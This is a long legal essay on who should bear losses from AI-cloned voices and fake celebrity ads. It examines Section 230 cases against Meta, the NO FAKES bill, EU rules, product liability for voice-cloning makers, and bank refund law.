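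In August 2026 Judge Pitts sanctioned Meta for losing the data. Meta said it had needed two years to discover that the data existed, which the judge called "simply not credible", according to AFP. He found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. Forrest had asked him to bar Meta from relying on Section 230 at all, Billionaires.Africa (2026) reported, but the judge chose milder sanctions, which Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) describes. Meta may not argue that Forrest needed its data to prove wrongdoing, and the jury will be told to treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped to create the advertisement.

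That instruction gives Forrest much of what the lost records might have shown, but perhaps not everything he needs. A tool that brightened his photograph contributed less to the fraud than one that wrote the promise of easy profits. AFP expected Meta to seek dismissal under Section 230 at a hearing before the end of 2026.

*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings Seeborg made on 24 March 2026, which suggest how much the tool has to contribute. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who lost money in the penny-stock fraud said that scammers used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's AI tool for advertisers. If an advertiser asks the tool to promote huge weekly returns, it produces several versions of the advertisement with new wording and pictures. Seeborg held that such wording would be Meta's own creation, even though the scammers had prompted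 it, and refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. Meta also argued that it hadn't known about the fraud because software had screened the advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to leave the screening to software.

*Suddeth v. Meta* concerned the same kind of fraud, but the plaintiffs were people whose likenesses the scammers had used. They alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and Meta had given them neutral tools for reaching an audience. So a platform may lose its protection by helping to write a fraudulent advertisement, but not by finding the people most likely to believe it. A large part of the case for platform liability depends on the platform's choice of audience, and this distinction leaves that part out.

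Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' suit in June, under a 1998 federal statute that blocks many class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with buying securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the 1998 statute. A different judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. The statute applies only to securities cases, so it should not affect Forrest's claim over the use of his likeness or a buyer's claim over a fake celebrity endorsement of a kitchen appliance.

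### What *California v. Meta* changes

The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) is the decision with the widest effect on these cases, though it did not concern scams. It arose from thousands of suits that accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media to be addictive and harmful to children. A trial judge ruled that Section 230 blocked some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed at once. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not appeal the ruling immediately.

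A party to a US federal case can normally appeal only after the final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important issue, separate from the merits, and that a later appeal could not effectively put right. Government officials with immunity from suit can use this exception because their immunity protects them from being put on trial at all. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it the same protection, but the court held that the statute provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial, so an appeal after judgment can correct any mistake. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to decide the point directly, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

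A platform can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 before the parties exchange evidence, as Meta did successfully in *Suddeth*. If the judge refuses, the platform usually has to go through evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial before a higher court will consider the point, unless the trial judge and the appeals court both agree to an early appeal. Meta got an early appeal in *Calise*, but the judge in the addiction litigation turned down its request for one. If Pitts rejects Meta's defence in *Forrest*, Meta could face a jury that has been told about the missing records before any appeals court considers whether Section 230 applies.

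Masnick says Section 230 was useful because it ended bad lawsuits quickly and cheaply, and that the ruling removes this benefit. He quotes a 2008 Ninth Circuit opinion that warned of websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Writing for the EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) says Meta can afford years of litigation but smaller services can't. In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, instead treats the ruling as a blow to the technology giants.

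Masnick overstates the change, since trial judges keep their power to dismiss and the Ninth Circuit had never held that platforms could appeal immediately. It had dismissed one such appeal in 2023, though without considering this argument. Cope's concern about cost is harder to answer, because a small service that loses its first motion now has a stronger reason to settle, even if it would have won on appeal.

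### The NO FAKES bill

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover fake endorsements or other replicas that aren't intimate.

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a broader right. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, although some members worried about its effect on free speech. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the House committee had not taken up the matching bill by then.

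The amended bill would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise the use of a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. People could license this property right but not sell it outright while alive. A licence granted by a living adult could last up to ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. After death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years, renewable for as long as they kept using the likeness publicly, up to 70 years.

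The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which that person did not perform, or in one altered enough to change its fundamental character. The definition excludes authorised sampling and remixing of recordings. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would be no defence.

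Liability would attach to making an unauthorised replica available to the public, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. The fake O'Leary advertisement was clearly made available to the public, but the call to the clerk in the invented case probably was not, because only one person heard it. Only the person copied, or someone who holds rights through them, could sue, so O'Leary would have a claim over the advertisement but the people who lost their savings would not.

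A platform built around user uploads, such as Facebook, would become liable only after it received a valid notice or court order about the specific material, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Meta could therefore keep what it earned from a fraudulent advertisement before anyone complained. On the bill's wording, the same rule seems to apply even if the platform's own tools helped make the replica. Most other defendants, including the person who posted the replica, would be liable only if they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out.

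After a valid notice, the platform would have to remove the material as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Platforms built around user uploads would also have to remove matching copies uploaded later, which they would find with a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file that identifies it almost with certainty. This works well against someone who reposts the same clip. A fraudster who generates a new video with a new script would probably evade it, and one who crops the old video might too, depending on the platform's fingerprinting method. The bill imposes no wider duty to search for replicas.

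An uploader who thinks the platform made a mistake could send a counter-notice, signed before a notary and under penalty of perjury. The platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person copied had sued. These requirements would probably deter most fraudsters, but they might also deter some lawful speakers who want to stay anonymous. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. The person copied could also have a court clerk issue a subpoena for the uploader's identity, without first showing a judge that the claim had merit.

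The bill would apply a separate test to companies that supply tools. They would be liable for a product that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", that has little other commercial use, or that they market for that purpose. This would cover a service built to imitate one singer without permission, but the maker of a voice cloner that works on anybody would probably not be liable under the bill for what users did with it.

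The standard damages depend on the kind of defendant and, for platforms, on whether they made a good-faith effort to comply.

| Defendant | Damages for publishing a replica | Damages for supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |
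| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |

A platform that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 limit after showing one fake video 150 times. The person copied could instead claim actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the replica, if the total was higher, and a court could add punitive damages for wilful violations. A platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica would owe only actual damages.

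Courts would also have to treat the bill as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not use that statute as a defence. The person copied would no longer need to show that Meta had broken a promise or helped to write the advertisement, only that Meta had ignored a valid notice.

### Europe's conditional protection

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a company that hosts other people's material from liability if the company doesn't know that the material is illegal. In a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it keeps the protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access. A sufficiently precise notice can establish that knowledge. As in the United States, the platform has no general duty to monitor what users post.

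In Europe, a platform's protection also depends on its being neutral. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its protection by optimising the presentation of sellers' offers or promoting them. Forrest makes a similar argument about Meta's advertising tools, and the European precedent might help him more than the American ones do.

Under the Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and keep a public archive of their advertisements. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for violations. The fines do not go to victims, but users can claim compensation under national law for losses that a platform causes by breaching the Act.

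Whether a replica is illegal depends on other EU law and each country's own law, not on the Digital Services Act. In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending the country's copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other personal characteristics shared without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. A Danish complainant could then use the EU notice procedure without having to prove fraud or damage to their reputation. The proposed start date was 31 March 2026, but anyone relying on the law should check the Danish statute book to see whether it took effect.

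In December 2025 the Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia*, a data protection case. An anonymous user of a Romanian classifieds site had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would normally satisfy the rules for hosts, but other sites had already copied it. The court still held that the site was a "controller" of the woman's personal data, meaning that it shared responsibility for how and why the data was used. The court relied partly on the site's terms, which let the site exploit users' advertisements for its own commercial purposes.

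A marketplace in that position must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can prove that the person shown explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The protection for hosts does not excuse a breach of these duties.

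Whether a platform must check a replica before publication depends largely on whether it contains sensitive information. This includes information about health, sex life and political opinions, but not normally an ordinary picture of someone's face. A fake advertisement in which a politician reveals an illness might therefore require a check, while one in which Forrest recommends a cryptocurrency probably would not. The site in *Russmedia* was a marketplace, and the court did not decide whether a social network has the same duty to check ordinary posts.

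## The maker of the tool should answer

The caller in the invented case has disappeared, but the company that sold the cloning tool is easier to find. It has paying customers, it earned a little from the clone, and it decided how hard it would be to copy a stranger's voice with the tool.

*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) makes a detailed case for suing such companies under existing American law. It focuses on sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and girls, because by its figures 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. That figure leaves out phone calls like the one to the clerk, and the argument needs some changes before it applies to theft.

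### The argument of *Deepfake Liability*

The authors first explain why other suits fail. Victims usually can't identify the user, and many of those they do identify are teenagers who cannot pay. Section 230 protects the platforms, so the authors call platform liability "a legal impossibility" unless someone repeals or rethinks the statute. Their claim is closer to the truth for ordinary posts, but it goes too far for paid advertisements, since a judge in California has held that Meta can lose its protection by helping to write one.

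Advocates of maker liability think makers are a fairer and more effective target. Makers keep the profits from their tools while victims bear the losses, and one change to a model's design affects everyone who uses it. Suing makers also requires no new statute. American judges developed modern product liability themselves in the 1960s and 1970s, and these advocates believe judges can extend it to AI software in the same way.

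Their main claim is that the software has a design defect because it lacks safety measures that would have been worth their cost. Courts call this comparison the risk-utility test. The claim doesn't rest on a mistake in production, and a warning wouldn't fix the defect. They propose that nobody should be able to use an image tool to make a sexual deepfake of a real person instantly, anonymously and without trace. A maker could put a hidden watermark in each image and keep records linking it to an account. It could also stop users from basing a sexual image on an uploaded photograph, so that they had to work from text alone. A company that took such reasonable precautions would escape liability even if a determined user got round them.

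The victim must also show that the maker owed her a duty of care, even though she never bought or used the product. Most courts extend the duty to anyone the product might foreseeably injure, and the authors say makers can no longer ignore sexual deepfakes. Makers will reply that somebody else created the image, but the authors compare them to a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable when a child fires it.

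Another obstacle is that product liability normally compensates emotional harm only when it follows a physical injury. The authors explain this limit as a way to keep the number of claimants manageable, and argue that it serves no purpose here because the claimants are a well-defined group, the people in the images. They would also let a victim claim the maker's profits instead of damages. A court could count as profits what the company saved by omitting the safeguards or, more drastically, everything it earned from the unsafe product.

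### What changes when the harm is theft

The ban on uploading photographs has no workable equivalent for voices. Voice-cloning tools exist to copy real people's voices, so a maker that refused to do so would have no product to sell. It can only check that the speaker agreed to be copied.

Filtering the output is harder too. Software can recognise a naked body in a picture, but a request to pay two invoices looks the same whether the finance chief or a thief typed it. A filter might catch a tearful plea for bail money, but it would miss the call asking the clerk to pay those invoices.

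Traceability carries over better, though the authors expect it to work mainly through "friction", a small obstacle that puts off people who act without much thought. That is plausible for schoolchildren, but a thief hoping to keep $340,000 will put up with more trouble and may have paid for the account with a stolen card. A watermark helps only if somebody recorded the call. The maker's logs could be more useful, because they might contain the words the clerk heard and show when someone generated them.

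The largest difference is the kind of loss. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say that carmakers are liable for defects even when the harm is purely economic, but in tort law that is mostly wrong. If a defective car just breaks down, most US courts leave the buyer to claim under the contract or warranty. This economic loss rule is a serious problem for the defrauded company, which lost only money and has no contract with the maker. The company needs courts to relax that rule, whereas Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues need them to relax one about emotional harm. The argument about a small group of claimants also helps the company less, because anyone with a telephone and a bank account might be the next victim.

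Fraud is an easier case than sexual imagery in one respect, because the company can prove its loss to the dollar and doesn't need the maker's profits as a substitute. The maker may have earned only a few dollars from the caller's subscription, so a claim for those profits would be worth little unless a court adopted the paper's more drastic measure.

### Design defect, applied to the call

The defrauded company would first have to show that the cloning tool is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as "tangible personal property", which software is not. But some judges have treated apps as products. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a Florida ruling about the Lyft app and a federal one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a companion chatbot. The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product only for claims that arose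 from defects in it. That distinction helps the defrauded company, because its complaint would be about the tool's missing consent check and not the words the tool generated.

The company would next have to prove the defect. Suppose that one clone in 100,000 leads to a loss of $340,000. The expected loss is then $3.40 per clone, and a consent check that stopped half of these frauds would save $1.70 per clone. If the check cost 20 cents per clone, including lost business from lawful customers, a tool without it would fail the risk-utility test. These figures are invented, and in a real case the two sides would dispute all of them, particularly the fraud rate, because makers know how many voices their customers clone but rarely learn which clones led to fraud.

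The company must next prove causation by showing that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped this caller. The caller had only a recording of the finance chief's conference talk, so a requirement that the person being cloned read a new sentence aloud would have been an obstacle. The maker would answer that the caller could have downloaded an open model instead. A jury might still find that this caller chose a commercial service for convenience and would have given up or done a worse job without it.

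Even if the company proved all this, the economic loss rule could defeat its claim. Calling software a product doesn't solve the problem, as European law shows. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, so a business that paid a thief would recover nothing under it.

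### Negligence and the thief's own crime

A negligence claim avoids the argument over what counts as a product. The company would say that a careful maker would have checked for consent, that this one didn't, and that the theft followed. The claim would still face the economic loss rule and the courts' reluctance to make one party pay for a stranger's crime.

American courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. But the crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a burglary doesn't excuse the locksmith who handed a stranger the house key without asking any questions.

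The playground comparison relies on this exception, but it makes the case look easier than it is. A child who picks up a gun barely understands what it does, so most of the blame falls on the adult who left it there, but the caller in the invented case is a competent adult who planned a theft. Lawsuits over handguns are a closer parallel, and they have gone badly for victims. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were remote from the criminals. Congress has since given the gun industry broad statutory protection.

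A hosted cloning service is less remote from the misuse than a gun maker is. It deals directly with the user, its computers produce each clip, and it can close an account at any time. A gun maker usually sells to a wholesaler and never sees the weapon again. This continuing control is the best argument for imposing a duty on the company, but a maker that has published its model for anyone to download no longer has that control.

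### What voice-cloning services check

To prove carelessness or a defect, the company would need evidence that better safeguards were practical. Some of the best evidence comes from *AI Voice Cloning* (2025), by the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. Its researchers opened accounts with six services and tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Four services required only a declaration, such as a ticked box, that the user had the right to copy the voice, and the researchers made their clones easily.

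| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Details needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own declaration | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify | User's own declaration | Name or email address, or both |
| PlayHT | User's own declaration | Name or email address, or both |
| Lovo | User's own declaration | Name or email address, or both |
| Descript | Technical obstacle | Name or email address, or both |
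| Resemble AI | Technical obstacle | More than a name and email address |

The test covered only six companies at one point in time, and it didn't measure how often criminals used any of them. It still weakens the defence of a maker that relied on a ticked box, because two competitors were already selling similar products with stronger checks. Courts treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof, so a maker couldn't defend itself just by showing that most of its rivals were equally lax.

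Consumer Reports recommended that services ask for a recording of a unique script, collect payment-card details so that investigators can trace users, watermark the audio, and block phrases common in scams. It also wanted them to prevent unauthorised clones of celebrities and politicians. That measure would have been relevant to the fake Biden call but would not protect a finance chief unknown to the public.

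Record-keeping is practical for video services. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues report that Synthesia, which makes videos with synthetic presenters, keeps a record of every video. After people used its service for misinformation, it also began adding a watermark that records where and how each such video was made. EU rules on labelling AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A label in a video file can warn someone watching the video, but not a clerk taking a phone call.

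A script check isn't foolproof either. A thief can use one tool to produce the required sentence in the victim's voice and then play it to another. This takes more effort and may leave traces in the recording, so the check would probably stop some thieves and slow down others.

### Knowledge of misuse and *Cox v. Sony*

The company could also accuse the maker of knowingly assisting the fraud. It could easily show that the maker gave substantial help, since the clone was the main means of deception. But it would usually have trouble showing that the maker actually knew about the fraud, because the maker's computers produced the audio automatically and no employee heard it.

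The U.S. Supreme Court's latest decision on liability for customers' wrongs arose from music piracy. Over roughly two years, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share songs illegally. The companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, which means the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it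 isn't enough.

A general voice cloner would easily pass this test because it has many other uses, such as audiobooks and dubbing. A tool advertised by its maker as a way to fool a bank's voice check would probably fail. The NO FAKES bill applies a similar test to tools.

*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it doesn't settle a fraud claim under state law, but Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for online businesses, including those in generative AI. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) says the majority seemingly rejected an older standard that made a company liable if it knew of infringement and contributed materially to it.

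Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had no good reason to exclude the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* explains that she drew on two recent decisions. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Both cases involved federal statutes, but the court relied on general principles that state judges may find persuasive. A maker that merely knows some of its customers are thieves would probably not be liable under either the majority's approach or Sotomayor's.

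The answer could change if, a week before the call, another victim had told the maker that the same account had cloned an executive's voice to steal money, and the maker had left the account open. A state court might find that the maker then knew enough to be an accomplice. *Cox* suggests that a federal court would find no liability on similar facts in a copyright case. But Cox sold only an internet connection, whereas the cloning service would have made the false voice itself.

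A tool's lawful uses help its maker rebut the charge that it intended the fraud, but they help much less against a claim of defective design. A carmaker can be liable for leaving out a cheap part that would have prevented a crash, even though nearly every car journey is lawful. A maker sued for leaving out a consent check would have to show that the check wasn't worth the expense and inconvenience, and lawful users would matter to that argument only to the extent that the check would have burdened them.

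### Suits by the people copied

The leading voice cases involve companies that chose whose voice to sell, which makes the claims simpler than one over a stranger's phone call.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors in New York, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, are suing Lovo, one of the six companies that Consumer Reports tested. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), clients on the freelance site Fiverr asked them for recordings and repeatedly assured them that the uses would be internal, academic or for testing. The actors allege that Lovo then cloned their voices and sold the clones. In *Opinion and Order* (2025), the ruling on whether the case could proceed, Judge Oetken acknowledged that some of the questions were new and that the answers might have significant consequences for the AI industry.

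Judge Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that a recent amendment about digital replicas of the dead had ended the protection of living people under New York's publicity statute. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the statute protected living people before the amendment, and that Oetken regarded a voice clone as a recognisable representation of a person. Pollock Cohen's *Lovo To Face New York Civil Rights Law Claims* (2025), from the actors' own law firm, reports that their claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices also went forward, as did one copyright claim, and that they may rewrite another. The actors lost their federal trademark claim and must still prove the facts behind the remaining claims. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the opinion a useful overview of the subject, though she might not agree with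 all of it.

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, says that Google copied his voice for the male host of NotebookLM, a product that turns a customer's documents into a podcast. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), he sues for unfair competition, unjust enrichment and violation of his right of publicity under both a California statute and judge-made law. According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, Google says the voice belongs to a paid professional actor. Greene's complaint cites a forensic analysis that gave 53% to 60% confidence that the voice was trained on his recordings. That is thin evidence on its own, but he also argues that how the voice was made doesn't matter if ordinary listeners reasonably took it for his.

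Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was about copied recordings and that copyright law therefore displaced his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to state court in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He reasoned that Greene objected to the product's imitation of his voice, not to the recordings that went into it. Copyright protects a particular recorded performance but not a voice. Breyer relied on *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which the carmaker had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler. Google argued that *Midler* didn't apply because a human had done the imitating, but Breyer said the principle covered imitation in general.

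In October 2026 a California state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint fails in law even if all the facts it alleges are true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Google must now answer the claims, but Greene, the former NPR host, still has to prove that the voice imitates his.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded damages to a voice actor whose recordings a media company had passed to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that China's protection of a person's voice extends to an AI version if listeners can link it to that person, and that owning the copyright in a recording doesn't give the owner permission to clone the speaker's voice. It ordered the media and software companies to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, but ordered no damages from three other businesses,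 which had distributed or used the product without being at fault.

These decisions give the finance chief limited help and the defrauded company almost none. Lovo picked a voice and profited from offering it to the public, and Greene alleges that Google did the same. The tool in the invented case will copy whatever recording a customer supplies, so its maker can argue that only the caller used the finance chief's voice. None of the claimants in these decisions lost money by believing a cloned voice, as the company did.

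The proposed class action against xAI comes closer, because it concerns a tool that responds to its users' requests. Women are suing the company over sexual images of them that Grok generated. In a procedural ruling in September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If the case reaches the merits, xAI will probably blame its users, as it did when it sued Terry Harwood, and the court may have to decide how far that defense protects the company when its own model generated the images.

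### Rules aimed at suppliers

Legislators and regulators can avoid many of these difficulties by imposing a duty on makers directly. The FTC's 2024 proposal on impersonating individuals would have covered firms that supply the "means and instrumentalities" of the fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a supplier would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use its product to pose as another person in commerce. The FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text.

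"Reason to know" is a lower standard than the actual knowledge that most states require for assisting fraud, and much lower than the intent that *Cox* requires in copyright. A maker that ignored a complaint about the caller's account would have reason to know. The proposal is less clear about a maker that has received no complaint but knows from the news that thieves use its product. If that were enough, every voice-cloning company would be liable. The defrauded company couldn't sue under the rule in any case.

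The FTC has since become more reluctant to blame suppliers. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

Minnesota has a stricter but narrower law, which since 1 August 2026 has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent. Companies face fines of $500,000 for each unlawful access or download, according to TechSpot. xAI sued in July, calling the law an overbroad restriction on free speech and calculating that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. The company also argued that the law might cover an AI picture of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers.

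Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in late July and again in September. In the second ruling he found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued, and that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. He did not base the decision on the free-speech arguments, so xAI may still win on them.

A state could hardly copy this law for voice fraud. Minnesota can tell companies to remove a function that has few lawful uses, but voice cloning has many. An equivalent law would have to require safeguards instead, and somebody would have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

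### Lawful users and open models

Safeguards can burden honest customers. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may want to rebuild their voice from old recordings, and a test that requires them to read a new sentence aloud would shut them out. An identity check could expose a whistleblower who uses a synthetic voice for protection, though a whistleblower doesn't need to copy any particular person. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that tracing users may discourage creative work, and suggest that firms require tracing only for images and videos of real people. That limit helps the makers of general image tools but does little for voice-cloning firms, whose tools copy real people almost every time.

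A company whose general-purpose model can write, draw and speak doesn't know what each customer will ask for, and a jury looking back at one theft may exaggerate how obvious the danger was. The risk-utility test partly addresses this problem, because it requires only precautions that were worth taking when the company designed the product. But defending its choice of precautions before juries in 50 states costs the company money even when it wins. Large firms can afford this more easily than a small maker of dubbing software.

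The hardest case for maker liability is an open model such as Alibaba's, whose maker can't check consent, keep logs or close an account. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that courts could hold whoever removes the safeguards liable instead of the original company, or treat the company as careful if its licence forbids removing them. They add that removing safeguards takes some expertise, which would deter casual users.

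These answers are more convincing for sexual images made by teenagers than for organised fraud. A licence term does little to deter someone already committing wire fraud, and one skilled programmer can package an altered model so that many unskilled thieves can use it. If the caller in the invented case had used such a package, the company could sue the programmer, who may be as anonymous as the caller, or Alibaba, which had no dealings with either of them.

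## Payment providers should bear the loss

Whichever cloning tool the caller used, the $400,000 went from the defrauded company's bank to accounts at other banks. These banks can see warning signs that the victim can't. The company's bank knows whether the clerk has paid these accounts before. A receiving bank knows when someone tries to send $200,000 abroad within an hour of its arrival in an account that usually holds a few hundred dollars. Either bank can hold the money while somebody checks the payment. These precautions work equally well however convincing the clone is, because nobody has to judge whether the voice was real.

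Banks can also spread the cost. British payment firms refunded £249.6 million to scam victims in the year to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which oversees the country's payment networks. That is less than £5 per British adult, whereas one victim may lose a lifetime's savings. A bank that has to pay for fraud also has more reason to invest in stopping it.

The banks reply that they obeyed a valid order from their own customer, and that questioning such orders would delay wages and house purchases. They also warn of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will cover their losses. A clerk who expects a refund has less reason to ring the finance chief back. Careful customers would then bear part of the cost through higher fees.

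### Who gave the order

In most countries, the outcome depends more on who gave the bank its instructions than on these arguments. If an impostor gave them, the payment is unauthorised and the bank normally has to refund it. If the customer gave them, the customer bears the loss unless a special scheme applies.

Suppose a thief clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother. If she sends $5,000 from her banking app, she has authorised the payment. If she reads out a passcode and the thief uses it to send the money, she has not authorised it. She can usually get her money back from the bank only in the second case, even though she believed the same voice and lost the same amount in both.

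For American consumers this follows from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. The official commentary includes transfers by a thief who obtained the means of access through fraud, so the passcode version qualifies. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A consumer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit then rises to $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so American law has already rejected the moral hazard argument for unauthorised payments.

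Regulation E excludes wire transfers, which banks send through dedicated networks. People often use them for large sums. In New York State's suit against Citibank, Judge Oetken, who also heard the Lovo case, ruled in January 2025 that the exclusion might not cover the first step of an online wire, when the bank takes the money from the consumer's account. Citibank appealed. Even if the ruling stands, it helps consumers only when a thief got into their account, not when they sent the wire themselves.

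### American businesses and Article 4A

Regulation E applies only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Most business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. Under it, a court first decides whether the customer authorised the order, either directly or through someone who could bind the customer under agency law. Making payments was part of the clerk's job, so the clerk's order binds the company.

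A company may have to bear the loss from a payment order that nobody there authorised if it had agreed on a security procedure with the bank, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. Judges consider the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court found a bank's procedure unreasonable after thieves took more than half a million dollars from a building company. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as highly suspicious, but nobody had acted on the warnings. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another court left a $440,000 loss with a customer that had refused the bank's offer to require two employees to approve each transfer.

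Article 4A also protects the bank that receives the money. That bank may credit an account by its number alone, even if the order names someone else, unless it actually knows that the name and number don't match. This gives the bank little incentive to check whether they match. A fraudster used false bank details to divert about $560,000 from Studco, a building-products company, to a stranger's account at a credit union. The credit union's software had generated warnings about the mismatch, but no employee had reviewed them. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the credit union because it did not actually know of the mismatch.

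Congress has not extended these refund rights to authorised payments. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee advanced bills that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud. At a hearing on 2 December, lawmakers asked who should pay when an AI agent exceeds its authority. FIS, a payments technology company, told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026).

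### *Philipp v Barclays*

English judges have also refused to make banks liable for authorised payments. A fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer visited their home and warned them of the fraud, but Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch and ordered the payments anyway, as Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023) recounts. She later sued the bank for carrying out her instructions.

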